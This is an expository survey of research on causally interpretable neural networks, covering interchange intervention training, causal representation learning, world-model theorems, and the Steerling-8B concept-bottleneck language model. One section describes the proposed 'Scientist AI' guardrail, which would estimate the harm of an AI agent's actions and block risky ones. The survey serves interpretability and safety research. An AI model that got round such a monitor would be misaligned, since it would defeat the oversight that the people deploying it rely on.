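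A network that predicts in one step could not easily match the simulator's feedback loops, so Esponera and Cinà deleted the terms that caused them. With this simplified simulator, the method gave lower average errors than standard training at all four times. But they tested it on only 30 simulated patients, which they considered too few for a test of statistical significance. When they restored the feedback loops, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time.

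Each module's loss is also more useful than a single score for the whole network because users can judge from it which parts of the explanation to trust. The loss was highest for the modules assigned to glucose in the blood and rapidly exchanging tissues, in slower tissues, and under the skin, so a doctor could reasonably trust the network's explanation of those steps less.

However, a network can be accurate on swaps even if the causal model is wrong about the body. Esponera and Cinà warn that training will also copy any mistakes in the causal model. Their simplification changed the simulator's predictions, though only within limits considered clinically acceptable. A network trained on the simplified model could therefore be easy to explain and still wrong about diabetes, just as a faithful model of the umbrella predictor is wrong about the town.

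### Another network as the causal model

A designer can use a second network as the causal model instead of writing one. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) did this to make smaller versions of BERT. Ordinary distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate the outputs and some of the internal activations of a larger "teacher". Wu and colleagues also swapped activations in matching layers of both networks, and trained the student to respond to each swap as the teacher did.

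With a 12-layer teacher and a six-layer student, the best version of the method lowered the student's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 15.69 to 13.45. The student's average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from 75.80 to 77.14. The student therefore gained from learning how the teacher's internal states affect the teacher's output. But the swapped parts aren't matched to named concepts, so what those states mean is still unknown. Distillation can make a smaller network behave more like the original without explaining how either one works.

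In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used causal proxy models to predict how a classifier's rating of a restaurant review would change if, for example, the reviewer had disliked the food. They used a collection in which people had edited 2,299 reviews to change what each said about the named concepts of food, service, noise or ambiance.

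The proxy starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give the same ratings. It reserves a group of activations for each of the four concepts. During training, the researchers replace the "food" activations with those from another review that criticises the food. The proxy must then output the rating that the original classifier gives to a version of the first review edited to criticise the food. The proxy can get the information that the food was bad only from the swapped activations, so it has to learn to carry that information there.

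When the classifier was BERT, the proxy's average error in predicting these changes was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. A simpler proxy that received a special token stating the change and used no swaps did equally well. The swaps were therefore unnecessary for predicting what the classifier would do, but they make the concepts easier to locate. In one example review, the "noise" activations depended most on "loud", and the "service" activations on "friendly" and "waiter", though also on "delicious", which is about food.

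The proxies rated reviews about as accurately as the original classifiers, so Wu and colleagues suggest using them as replacements. This would turn a post-hoc explanation into built-in interpretability, since the concept activations would help produce the ratings people see. It also answers one of Rudin's objections, because users would no longer have to trust one model to explain another. The proxy with swaps explained its own ratings better than the simpler proxy did. For GPT-2, its error was 0.41, compared with 0.55 for the simpler proxy, when the researchers used similar reviews from the collection instead of edited reviews written by people.

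Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, apply the idea to explanations written in words. Their system explains classifiers that take both an image and text, such as detectors of offensive memes. A small version of GPT-2 takes the classifier's internal representation of the input and generates an explanation. A copy of the classifier's last few layers then has to recover the classifier's answer from GPT-2's output. During training, the researchers make the same swaps in the original layers and the copy, and penalise any difference in the results.

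Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested four classifiers on three tasks by altering the internal representation until the classifier changed its answer, then checking whether the explainer's answer changed too. On a combined score that also counted how often the explainer gave a usable answer, the full system did best in 10 of 12 cases. This is evidence that the explainer tracks the classifier's answers, but the reasons it gives could still be wrong. When one classifier said that a picture showed a storm, the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". They take this as a sign that the classifier may have used a shortcut, but testing that would require showing it the same scene in colour.

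### From one task to a general model

CAuSE is the largest of these projects, with about 450 million trained parameters in the explainer. The largest classifier it explains is based on Qwen2-VL-2B, which has about two billion parameters, but the method does not change that model, and the swaps reach only its final layers. Researchers have used swaps on larger models to analyse finished networks. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits the study of Alpaca, which has seven billion parameters, with making swaps practical beyond small controlled settings. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses swaps as a training signal in Gemma 2 2B to find the activations that carry a variable, not to make the model adopt a new causal structure.

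The main obstacle to training a general model this way is probably supplying the causal structure, not computing power. Tomaszewski (2026) emphasises in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* that a researcher has to supply this structure in interchange intervention training. The digit task took one short rule, but a general model would need many causal models and a way to tell which one applies. Of the projects described here, causal distillation comes closest to general training, since its students learned to predict ordinary text. However, it has no written causal model, so it doesn't name the parts it swaps.

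The designer must then find a suitable place in the network for every variable. For the digit task, the variables had to lie directly above the matching quadrants of the image, and placing them near the end of the network did not work. For MQNLI, the first few layers of BERT worked less well than the later ones. Geiger and colleagues found that the choice of assignment also mattered substantially for ReaSCAN. They tried several options to find what worked, which is manageable for five variables but would be much harder for thousands that share the same layers. Gupta and colleagues list putting many circuits into one network as future work.

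Even a perfect match explains only the steps the causal model includes. The causal model for the digit task starts from the correct label of each digit and applies the pointing rule. It can explain why the network reported the bottom-left digit, but not why the network read that digit as a 7 or what it would do with a photograph of a dog. Training a general model to follow a causal model of addition would not explain its answers about medicine unless another causal model covered them.

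In these experiments, the added structure rarely made the networks less accurate, and it often helped them with new combinations. But for most of the tasks, the designers could write down a solution, so the causal model gave the network useful information as well as constraining it. For much of what people ask a language model, nobody can supply that information, so the effect on accuracy could be quite different.

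## Learning causal structure that no one has written down

Interchange intervention training requires a causal model that someone has written. A domain-general model might instead get its causal structure from a learning algorithm that finds the causal variables in raw data. Ordinary training could also already produce these variables, because a model that performs well in enough different situations may need them.

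### From pixels to variables

Most research on causality starts with data that people have already divided into meaningful variables, such as exercise and heart failure. A photograph contains only pixels. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the problem of getting from one to the other. They write the observations as

$$X = G(S_1, \dots, S_n)$$

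where $X$ might be the pixels, $S_1$ to $S_n$ are a much smaller number of hidden causal variables, and $G$ is an unknown function that turns them into a picture. Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden variables and the causal relations between them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) contrasts this with causal discovery, which looks for the relations between variables that someone has already supplied.

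A network for this purpose could have an encoder that reduces a picture to a few numbers, a middle part that applies causal rules to them, and a decoder that redraws the picture. If it worked, people could explain its output using the variables in the middle.

Schölkopf and colleagues suggest finding the right variables by looking for those that make changes in the world simple to describe. Suppose a robot's finger moves and knocks over a cube. Many pixels change, but in a good causal description only the positions of the finger and the cube do. The general idea, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that most causal rules stay the same when circumstances change.

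### Two descriptions of the same data

Earlier work on this problem mostly looked for disentangled representations, in which each learned variable corresponds to one independent feature of the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can find them for arbitrary data without further assumptions.

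Imagine a collection of pictures of a grey disc. Let $z_1$ be its size and $z_2$ its brightness, both measured from their averages. The two are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the point (0, 0), so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

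$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are also independent, with the same bell curves, but $u_1$ is high for large, bright discs and $u_2$ is high for small, bright discs.

Consider two programs that draw discs. One picks $z_1$ and $z_2$ at random and draws the corresponding disc. The other picks $u_1$ and $u_2$, converts them back into a size and a brightness, and draws that disc. Both produce the same pictures equally often, so an algorithm given only pictures cannot tell which program made them, however many it is given. Any other angle would work too, so there are infinitely many alternative pairs.

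The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent variables with a probability density. If the variables don't follow a bell curve, one can stretch each variable until it does, rotate them all together, and then undo the stretching.

Real data may have structure that arbitrary data lack, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that some methods may naturally settle on the right variables. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the features well, but the researchers could not identify them without labels for the true features. This is a serious problem for explanation, because someone who trained one such model would not know whether its first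 variable represented size or a mixture of size and brightness.

### What tells the descriptions apart

Interventions can help us choose between the two descriptions. Suppose someone enlarges a disc without changing its brightness, and we have pictures from before and after. If $(z_1, z_2)$ goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), then $(u_1, u_2)$ goes from about (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 0). One variable changes in the first description and both change in the second. If we assume that each intervention changes a single variable, only the first description, size and brightness, fits.

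Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022). Under mild assumptions, pairs of observations from before and after random interventions are enough to identify the causal variables and their relations, even if nobody records what the interventions were. Their method worked on simple images, including simulated scenes of a robot handling objects.

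Researchers have found several other kinds of information that can make the variables identifiable. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) and *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) list many of them. In the disc example, they would look like this:

- **Labels:** someone measures the size of the disc in some of the pictures.
- **Time:** the pictures are frames of a film, so the algorithm can see how each variable develops.
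- **Several views:** two cameras record the same disc, and only some of the variables affect both.
- **Different environments:** the distribution of sizes changes from one collection to another, while the distribution of brightness stays the same.
- **Sparsity:** only a few of the hidden variables are involved in any one observation.

Each kind of information works only under its own mathematical conditions. The choice of information also affects which variables the algorithm finds. If a machine could only make discs larger and brighter together, in equal steps, the algorithm would be more likely to find $u_1$ than size from the pairs of pictures. Schölkopf and colleagues say that with real data, too, the variables a method can extract, and how finely it divides them, depend on the interventions and changes in the data.

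Even a successful method usually recovers the variables in an unknown order and on an unknown scale, and it does not name them. A person still has to look at what each variable does and identify it, for example as size. This may be hard for a variable that people do not normally think about.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, connect this work with causal abstraction. They learn a causal model from measurements of a more detailed system, rather than testing one that an expert has proposed. They prove that this is possible in principle when a small number of hidden variables can summarise the influences among the measurements. If the method worked on a language model's activations, researchers would no longer have to guess the causal model first. However, a small number of hidden variables may not be enough to summarise the influences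 within a language model.

### Identifying only the concepts people want

Recovering every hidden variable behind ordinary text or photographs is a very ambitious goal. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) pursue the easier goal of identifying only a chosen set of concepts. They treat a concept as a direction $a$ in the space of hidden variables $z$, and measure its strength in a picture by the inner product $\langle a, z\rangle$. For example, a dark red object has a high value in the direction for redness.

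The method compares a general collection of data with filtered collections, for example one that keeps only pictures of objects with roughly a given redness $b$. If the filter has Gaussian errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the two densities are related by

$$\ln \frac{p_{\text{filtered}}(z)}{p_{\text{general}}(z)} = -\frac{(b - \langle a, z\rangle)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side depends on the picture only through its redness. A network that learns to tell the two collections apart therefore has to learn redness and can ignore the picture's other properties.

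Rajendran and colleagues proved that $n + 2$ collections, including the general one, are typically enough to identify $n$ concepts. With 1,000 hidden dimensions, identifying five concepts would take about seven collections, whereas most earlier guarantees would require about 1,000. The concepts must be distinct directions, and the filters must vary enough to separate them. For example, given any two concepts, some collection must filter on the first but not the second. On artificial data with two to four concepts, the learned values explained 94–99% of the variation in the true ones.

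They also tried the idea on LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They assumed that LLaMA already represented truthfulness as a direction, and adjusted its activations along directions computed from pairs of true and false answers. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, slightly above the 28.8% for an earlier steering method. The adjustment also made LLaMA worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.16 to 2.61. These results give some support to the steering method, but they don't test the theorem, because the researchers assumed what the theorem is meant to guarantee.

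This target suits interpretability better than full recovery, since nobody needs an explanation with 1,000 variables. But it brings back part of the original difficulty. Someone has to decide which concepts matter and find data in which those concepts vary, and the model may represent everything else in a form no one can follow.

### Why a robust agent needs a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes good decisions under a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge the patients' risks well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

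The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions. In the town with the rain and the umbrellas, suppose an agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether the pavement is wet. We announce that we will make it rain with probability $q$, and will otherwise keep the pavement dry. If rain wets the pavement with probability $p$, the pavement will be wet with probability $qp$. The best guess changes from "dry" to "wet" when $qp$ passes ½, so if the agent switches at $q = 0.625$, we can infer that $p$ is 0.8. Forcing umbrellas up or down would never change a good agent's guess, so umbrellas would not appear in the recovered model. With enough questions of this kind, we can recover all the variables that affect the score, the arrows between them and their probabilities.

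Real agents make mistakes. Let $\delta$ be the agent's regret, the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. Each probability in the recovered model has an error of at most $\gamma(\delta)$, which is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The recovered model may also miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out decisions with low regret.

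The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. Guessing whether the pavement is wet qualifies, but mopping it does not. Richens and Everitt expect that a proof without this assumption is possible.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent does well under every mixture of "local" interventions on the environment's variables. These set or shift a variable without looking at the others.
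- The variables include every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.

The third assumption is extremely demanding, and a language model that handles most new situations well does not satisfy it. Richens and Everitt expect that part of the causal model could still be recovered from an agent that copes with fewer changes. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will succeed. If two causal models fit the training data equally well, as with the rotated variables, the agent cannot learn which is right and so cannot be fully robust.

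### From changing environments to changing goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act on their environment and pursue many different goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that every state is reachable from every other. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability $P$. A goal can have up to $n$ steps, and the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

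They recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues, since a competent agent will go for the one it is more likely to achieve. The error in each recovered probability $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent and an action that works half the time, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and at most 0.05 if it can handle goals with 201. Agents that optimise only for the immediate result of an action don't need such a model, and Richens and colleagues proved that we can't learn anything about the probabilities from their behaviour.

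In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. However, the result is less causal than the 2024 theorem. It recovers the likely outcomes of each action, but when two features of a state change together, it generally cannot identify which one caused the other.

### Why such a model may still be unreadable

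Both theorems are about what can be inferred from an agent's behaviour, so they apply whatever is inside the agent. A table listing the best decision for every possible change would satisfy the first theorem, even though no entry represented rain. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that a world model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses one to plan.

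The recovered model also describes the environment. Richens and Everitt hope to extract readable causal models of systems that people do not yet understand, such as plasmas in fusion research, from AI systems that control them well. Physicists could learn a great deal about plasma from such a model but, like a correct model of the town, it would not explain how the AI system arrived at a particular decision. Someone also has to list the variables or states before the model can be extracted.

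### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict its training data almost perfectly without learning the simple rules that produced them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with an inductive bias probe, which, unlike an ordinary probe, tests what the network tends to learn next.

Take a walker on a line with five positions. The network reads sequences of steps such as "right, left, right" and has learned to predict which steps are possible. The true state is the walker's position. The test has four steps:

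1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network a little further on a small number of sequences with their labels.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the predictions.

If the network thinks in terms of positions, it should treat "right, left, right" and "right" alike, since both end in the same place. Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the network's prediction after training on dataset $D$. One score measures how often sequences with the same state get the same prediction, and the other how often sequences with different states get different ones:

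$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\left[\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr\left[\hat{m}_D(x) \ne \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\right]$$

A network needs to score well on both, because one that always predicted 1 would get a perfect R-IB. On the line with five positions, a transformer whose top predictions were always legal steps scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

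The main experiment used planets. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. It explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

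for two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$. The predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a model that had access to the true masses, speeds and positions.

That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the orbits contained little evidence about one of the quantities in the law. But this can't fully explain the result, because three of the five formulas left out distance, which was available to the network in every sequence.

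Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. A transformer pretrained on millions of games treated move sequences that led to the same board no more alike than an untrained one did. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves, which is enough information to predict a legal move. Yet Richens and Everitt describe an earlier study in which researchers changed an Othello network's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match. A network can apparently use a readable representation for the task it was trained on and still rely on something else when it learns a new task.

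These results don't contradict the theorems, because predicting the next position in familiar kinds of solar system is much easier than making good decisions after any change to the environment. Each network was also trained on one kind of data, so a domain-general model might do better. Vafa and colleagues point out that in 2023 another group did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, using a network with his laws of motion built in. That imposed structure led to a readable law that the transformer had not found by itself.

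### Causal structure in language models

In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, an early test on language models, Musker and Pavlick (2024) used a psychological theory of how people understand objects such as mops. According to the theory, whether an object works depends directly on its physical structure and what someone does with it. The reason it was made and the user's goal matter mainly by affecting those two. The theory therefore predicts that people will change their judgement more if they learn that a mop has plastic bags on the end instead of cloth than if they learn that it was made for some other purpose.

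GPT-4 followed the human pattern closely, with a correlation of 0.88 when it answered yes or no. Musker and Pavlick found no clear evidence of the pattern in GPT-3 or Falcon-40B. The correlation by itself is weak evidence, since GPT-3 reached 0.81 in one version of the test. The experiment measured only answers, and Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 processed the questions as people do.

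Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, also looked inside the models. They gave 46 language models and 142 people short problems about everyday causes and effects. For example, Ali is south of a painting and turns around. Is the painting now north or south of Ali? Turning around doesn't change the answer, but people did better when a city such as Chicago replaced the painting. In another problem, Ali turns on the stove while a drink or a dish is on the table. Most people (79%) realised that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% realised that stew would. The models made similar mistakes. People averaged 71%, and the model that resembled them most, Gemma 4 12B, scored 61%.

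The researchers then studied attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information from one word to another. They ran interchange interventions on each head, using pairs of slightly different problems. A head was sensitive to the abstract relation if changing "north" to "south" affected the answer most, and to content if changing "painting" to "mountain" did. Gemma had both kinds, and switching off the heads most sensitive to content made its answers less accurate and much less like people's. Switching off the heads sensitive to the abstract relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. Results were similar across 15 models.

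This is fairly good evidence that these models rely on more than an abstract causal model to solve such problems. A causal model with variables for direction and turning would wrongly predict the same answer for Chicago and the painting, so an accurate explanation has to mention the content. Studdiford and Lupyan do not conclude that language models lack world models. They mainly measured how closely models resembled people, and stronger models resembled people less because they made fewer mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, but the researchers did not examine either model's internal mechanisms. The better models may reason more abstractly, or they may just have learned more patterns.

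### A general system that states its theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a general AI system, called "Scientist AI", whose purpose is explicit causal explanation. A world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. The system would not pursue goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues want it to help scientists, to help researchers build more capable AI safely, and to act as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's next action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

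The system would explain an answer with a short summary, and a person or another AI could ask it to justify any step in more detail. Bengio and colleagues expect its theories to be interpretable for much the same reason scientific theories usually are.

They would not have the system choose a single theory. It would weigh many theories $T$ by Bayes' rule, according to how well each explains the data $D$ and how plausible it was beforehand:

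$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

This is a sensible response to the identifiability problem, but it does not solve it. The two programs that draw discs explain the pictures equally well, so $P(D \mid T)$ is the same for both and their relative weights never change. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the system closer to the correct probabilities, but even with those, we could not tell which program is right without data from interventions.

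Faithfulness is another difficulty. The plan uses neural networks to approximate the probabilities because exact calculation would take too long, so a person might be able to read the theory and still not know whether the network's answer followed from it. Researchers would have to test this, for example by changing one claim in the theory and checking that the answers changed as they should.

Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the idea. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July on the formal safety case, a structured argument that such a system would be safe. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development, so nobody can yet run that test on a finished Scientist AI.

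## Routing predictions through named concepts

The designers of a concept bottleneck choose a list of concepts before training, and the network has to score every concept and base its prediction on the scores. A method that learns causal variables from data instead leaves people to work out what each variable means. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks for classifiers in 2020. Guide Labs, an AI company, has since built a version into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts.

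### From an input to concepts to an answer

Suppose a network has to name the species of a bird in a photograph $x$. One part of it, $\phi$, turns the photograph into a list of concept scores $c$, such as 0.9 for "red breast" and 0.1 for "webbed feet". Another part, $\psi$, turns the scores into a species $y$:

$$x \xrightarrow{\phi} c \xrightarrow{\psi} y$$

If $\psi$ is linear, the score for "robin" is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so we can see how much "red breast" added to it.

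The training photographs need labels for both the concepts and the species, because the network learns from two losses. The concept loss penalises wrong concept scores, and the prediction loss penalises wrong species predictions. Designers can train the part that scores concepts and the part that predicts species together or one after the other.

In this strict form, the answer can depend only on the listed concepts. If the list leaves out the shape of the beak, the network has no proper way to use it, and Gao and colleagues note that accuracy often falls. Many later designs therefore add a side channel, a set of unlabelled variables that carries what the concepts miss. A 2024 version for generative models also adds a penalty when the side channel duplicates the named concepts.

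### Dividing up the score for a word

An ordinary language model multiplies its final hidden state $h$ by a vector $w_y$ to get a score for each possible word $y$. Steerling has a concept module just before this step, which rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is a vector that the model has learned for that concept. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same for the unnamed concepts in the side channel. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left of $h$. Multiplying by $w_y$ divides the word's score in the same way:

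$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot w_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot w_y) + \varepsilon \cdot w_y$$

For example, imagine a model with two named concepts that has to continue "In the park, he picked up the" with either "bat" or "ball":

| | Strength | Adds to "bat" | Adds to "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| Animals | 0.3 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 |
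| Unnamed concepts | | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Remainder | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4.0 | 4.5 |

With these totals, the model gives "ball" a probability of 62%. If we turn "baseball" down from 0.9 to 0.1, the total for "bat" falls by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to 2.4, and the total for "ball" falls by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to 2.1. "Bat" is now more likely, at 57%. We can work this out from the table without running the model again.

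Turning a concept down can also make some words more likely. Setting "animals" to zero would raise "ball" by 0.3, because the concept had been lowering it. When Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling, suppressed its concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only a concept's positive contributions.

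The calculation works only if we hold the remainder fixed. It is defined as $h$ minus the concepts, so recomputing it after the change would put back what we had taken out. For the same reason, when nobody edits a concept, $\bar{h}$ equals $h$, and the output layer receives the same state as it would without the module. This equality would hold for any list of vectors, including random ones, so it isn't evidence that the concepts mean anything or that the model relies on them. Both depend on how the model was trained.

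### A library of concepts for general text

Nobody had a list of concepts that covered ordinary web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code. Madsen and colleagues made one in three stages, with a system they call Atlas:

1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. A language model tagged each chunk with about 10 to 15 short phrases for such things as its topic, purpose and tone, which produced 14 million different tags.
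2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts and used it to label about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all describe what a text is about, and 38% of the concepts belong to science. About 80 labels describe tone.

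The labels fit the text fairly loosely. A language model rated their relevance to new chunks at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 meant a tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. People rated smaller samples from the first two stages about 0.4 points higher than the language model did.

A human study tested whether the names made sense. Nine annotators reviewed 100 concepts, typically with three people per concept. They saw only the words that were unusually common in chunks with the concept's label, and tried to name what the words had in common. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and mostly noise in 17%. Together, eight annotators then rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names people had written. Names of similar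 but incorrect concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

This is reasonable evidence that the names describe real patterns in text, at least for the sampled concepts. But the study compared the names with words from the labelled text and did not involve Steerling, so the model could have learned something different for the same name.

### Training the model to use the library

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in hidden tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens whose contents it can fill in any order. A label covers a whole chunk and does not identify the tokens that express the concept, so the concept loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's hidden tokens:

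$$k_i^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$$

If the strengths at three hidden tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss compares this number with the label.

Training also uses three other losses. The usual language-modelling loss penalises wrong guesses about the hidden tokens. A reconstruction loss trains the 101,196 unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out, and an independence loss penalises them for repeating what the named ones already represent. Madsen and colleagues also deleted the remainder at random during training to make the model rely on it less. Starting in mid-training, a shorter second stage, they let only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones contribute to each prediction.

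They also tried a strict bottleneck, with the remainder removed. In a smaller test model, this lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31% and made the model clearly worse at predicting text, even with three unnamed concepts for every named one. They therefore kept the remainder in Steerling.

### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a particular kind of explanation, if training produces a model that meets five conditions:

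- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a chosen error.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create.
- Interpretation: the description of each variable correctly states what the variable represents.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports what is left over.

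The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. Nativeness is the path test that Gao and colleagues use, and the other four conditions add further requirements. Agreement holds exactly for edits inside the concept module, as in the baseball example, because the output score is a simple sum.

In practice, Guide Labs mostly steers Steerling another way, by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state at several earlier layers. The effect then has to pass through the rest of the network. After the first stage of training, for about a third of the concepts, adding the concept's own vector never made the module detect that concept, however strong the vector was. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the model not having been exposed to such additions in training, which is a failure of validity.

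They then trained the model to respond to added vectors, and steering improved. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, before steering training | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before steering training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after steering training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

On a measure that combines both scores, steering did about as well as prompting the earlier version. Steering is therefore a usable control, but not clearly better than a prompt.

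Such vectors may also not always act in proportion to their size. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered common language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Adding two vectors that each steered towards one task could also steer towards an unrelated one. The last step of Steerling is linear by design, so these results do not affect how a score is divided, but they do mean that steering at earlier layers needs its own tests.

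Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation, which have weaker support. It uses Integrated Gradients to show which words in the prompt mattered, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this method can be no better than guessing about a model's behaviour near an input. The baseline is the token that hides words in training, so the model has learned to process it. But the method also relies on blends of that token and the real word, which the model does not see in training. Steerling also retrieves similar passages from its training data to show where an output came from, but Madsen and colleagues point out that similarity does not show that a passage influenced the output.

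### Whether the cost grows with scale

Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presented the model as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its context, to concepts and to training data. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this claim. In June it launched Clarity, an AI platform that runs on Steerling. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes the platform as a research preview for invited users. The company's own researchers also ran the experiments on cost, which they published in August.

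They trained four families of models: ordinary ones that predict the next token, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept module. Within each family, they found the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ that a given amount of computation $C$ could achieve, and fitted a curve:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

For next-token models, $\alpha$ was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it, so ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 13% and 15%. For diffusion models, $\alpha$ was −0.053 without it and −0.072 with it, so the loss fell by about 11% and 15%. If the module imposed a penalty that grew with computation, the models with it should have improved more slowly. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module causes only a small, fixed shift in the curve for each kind of model.

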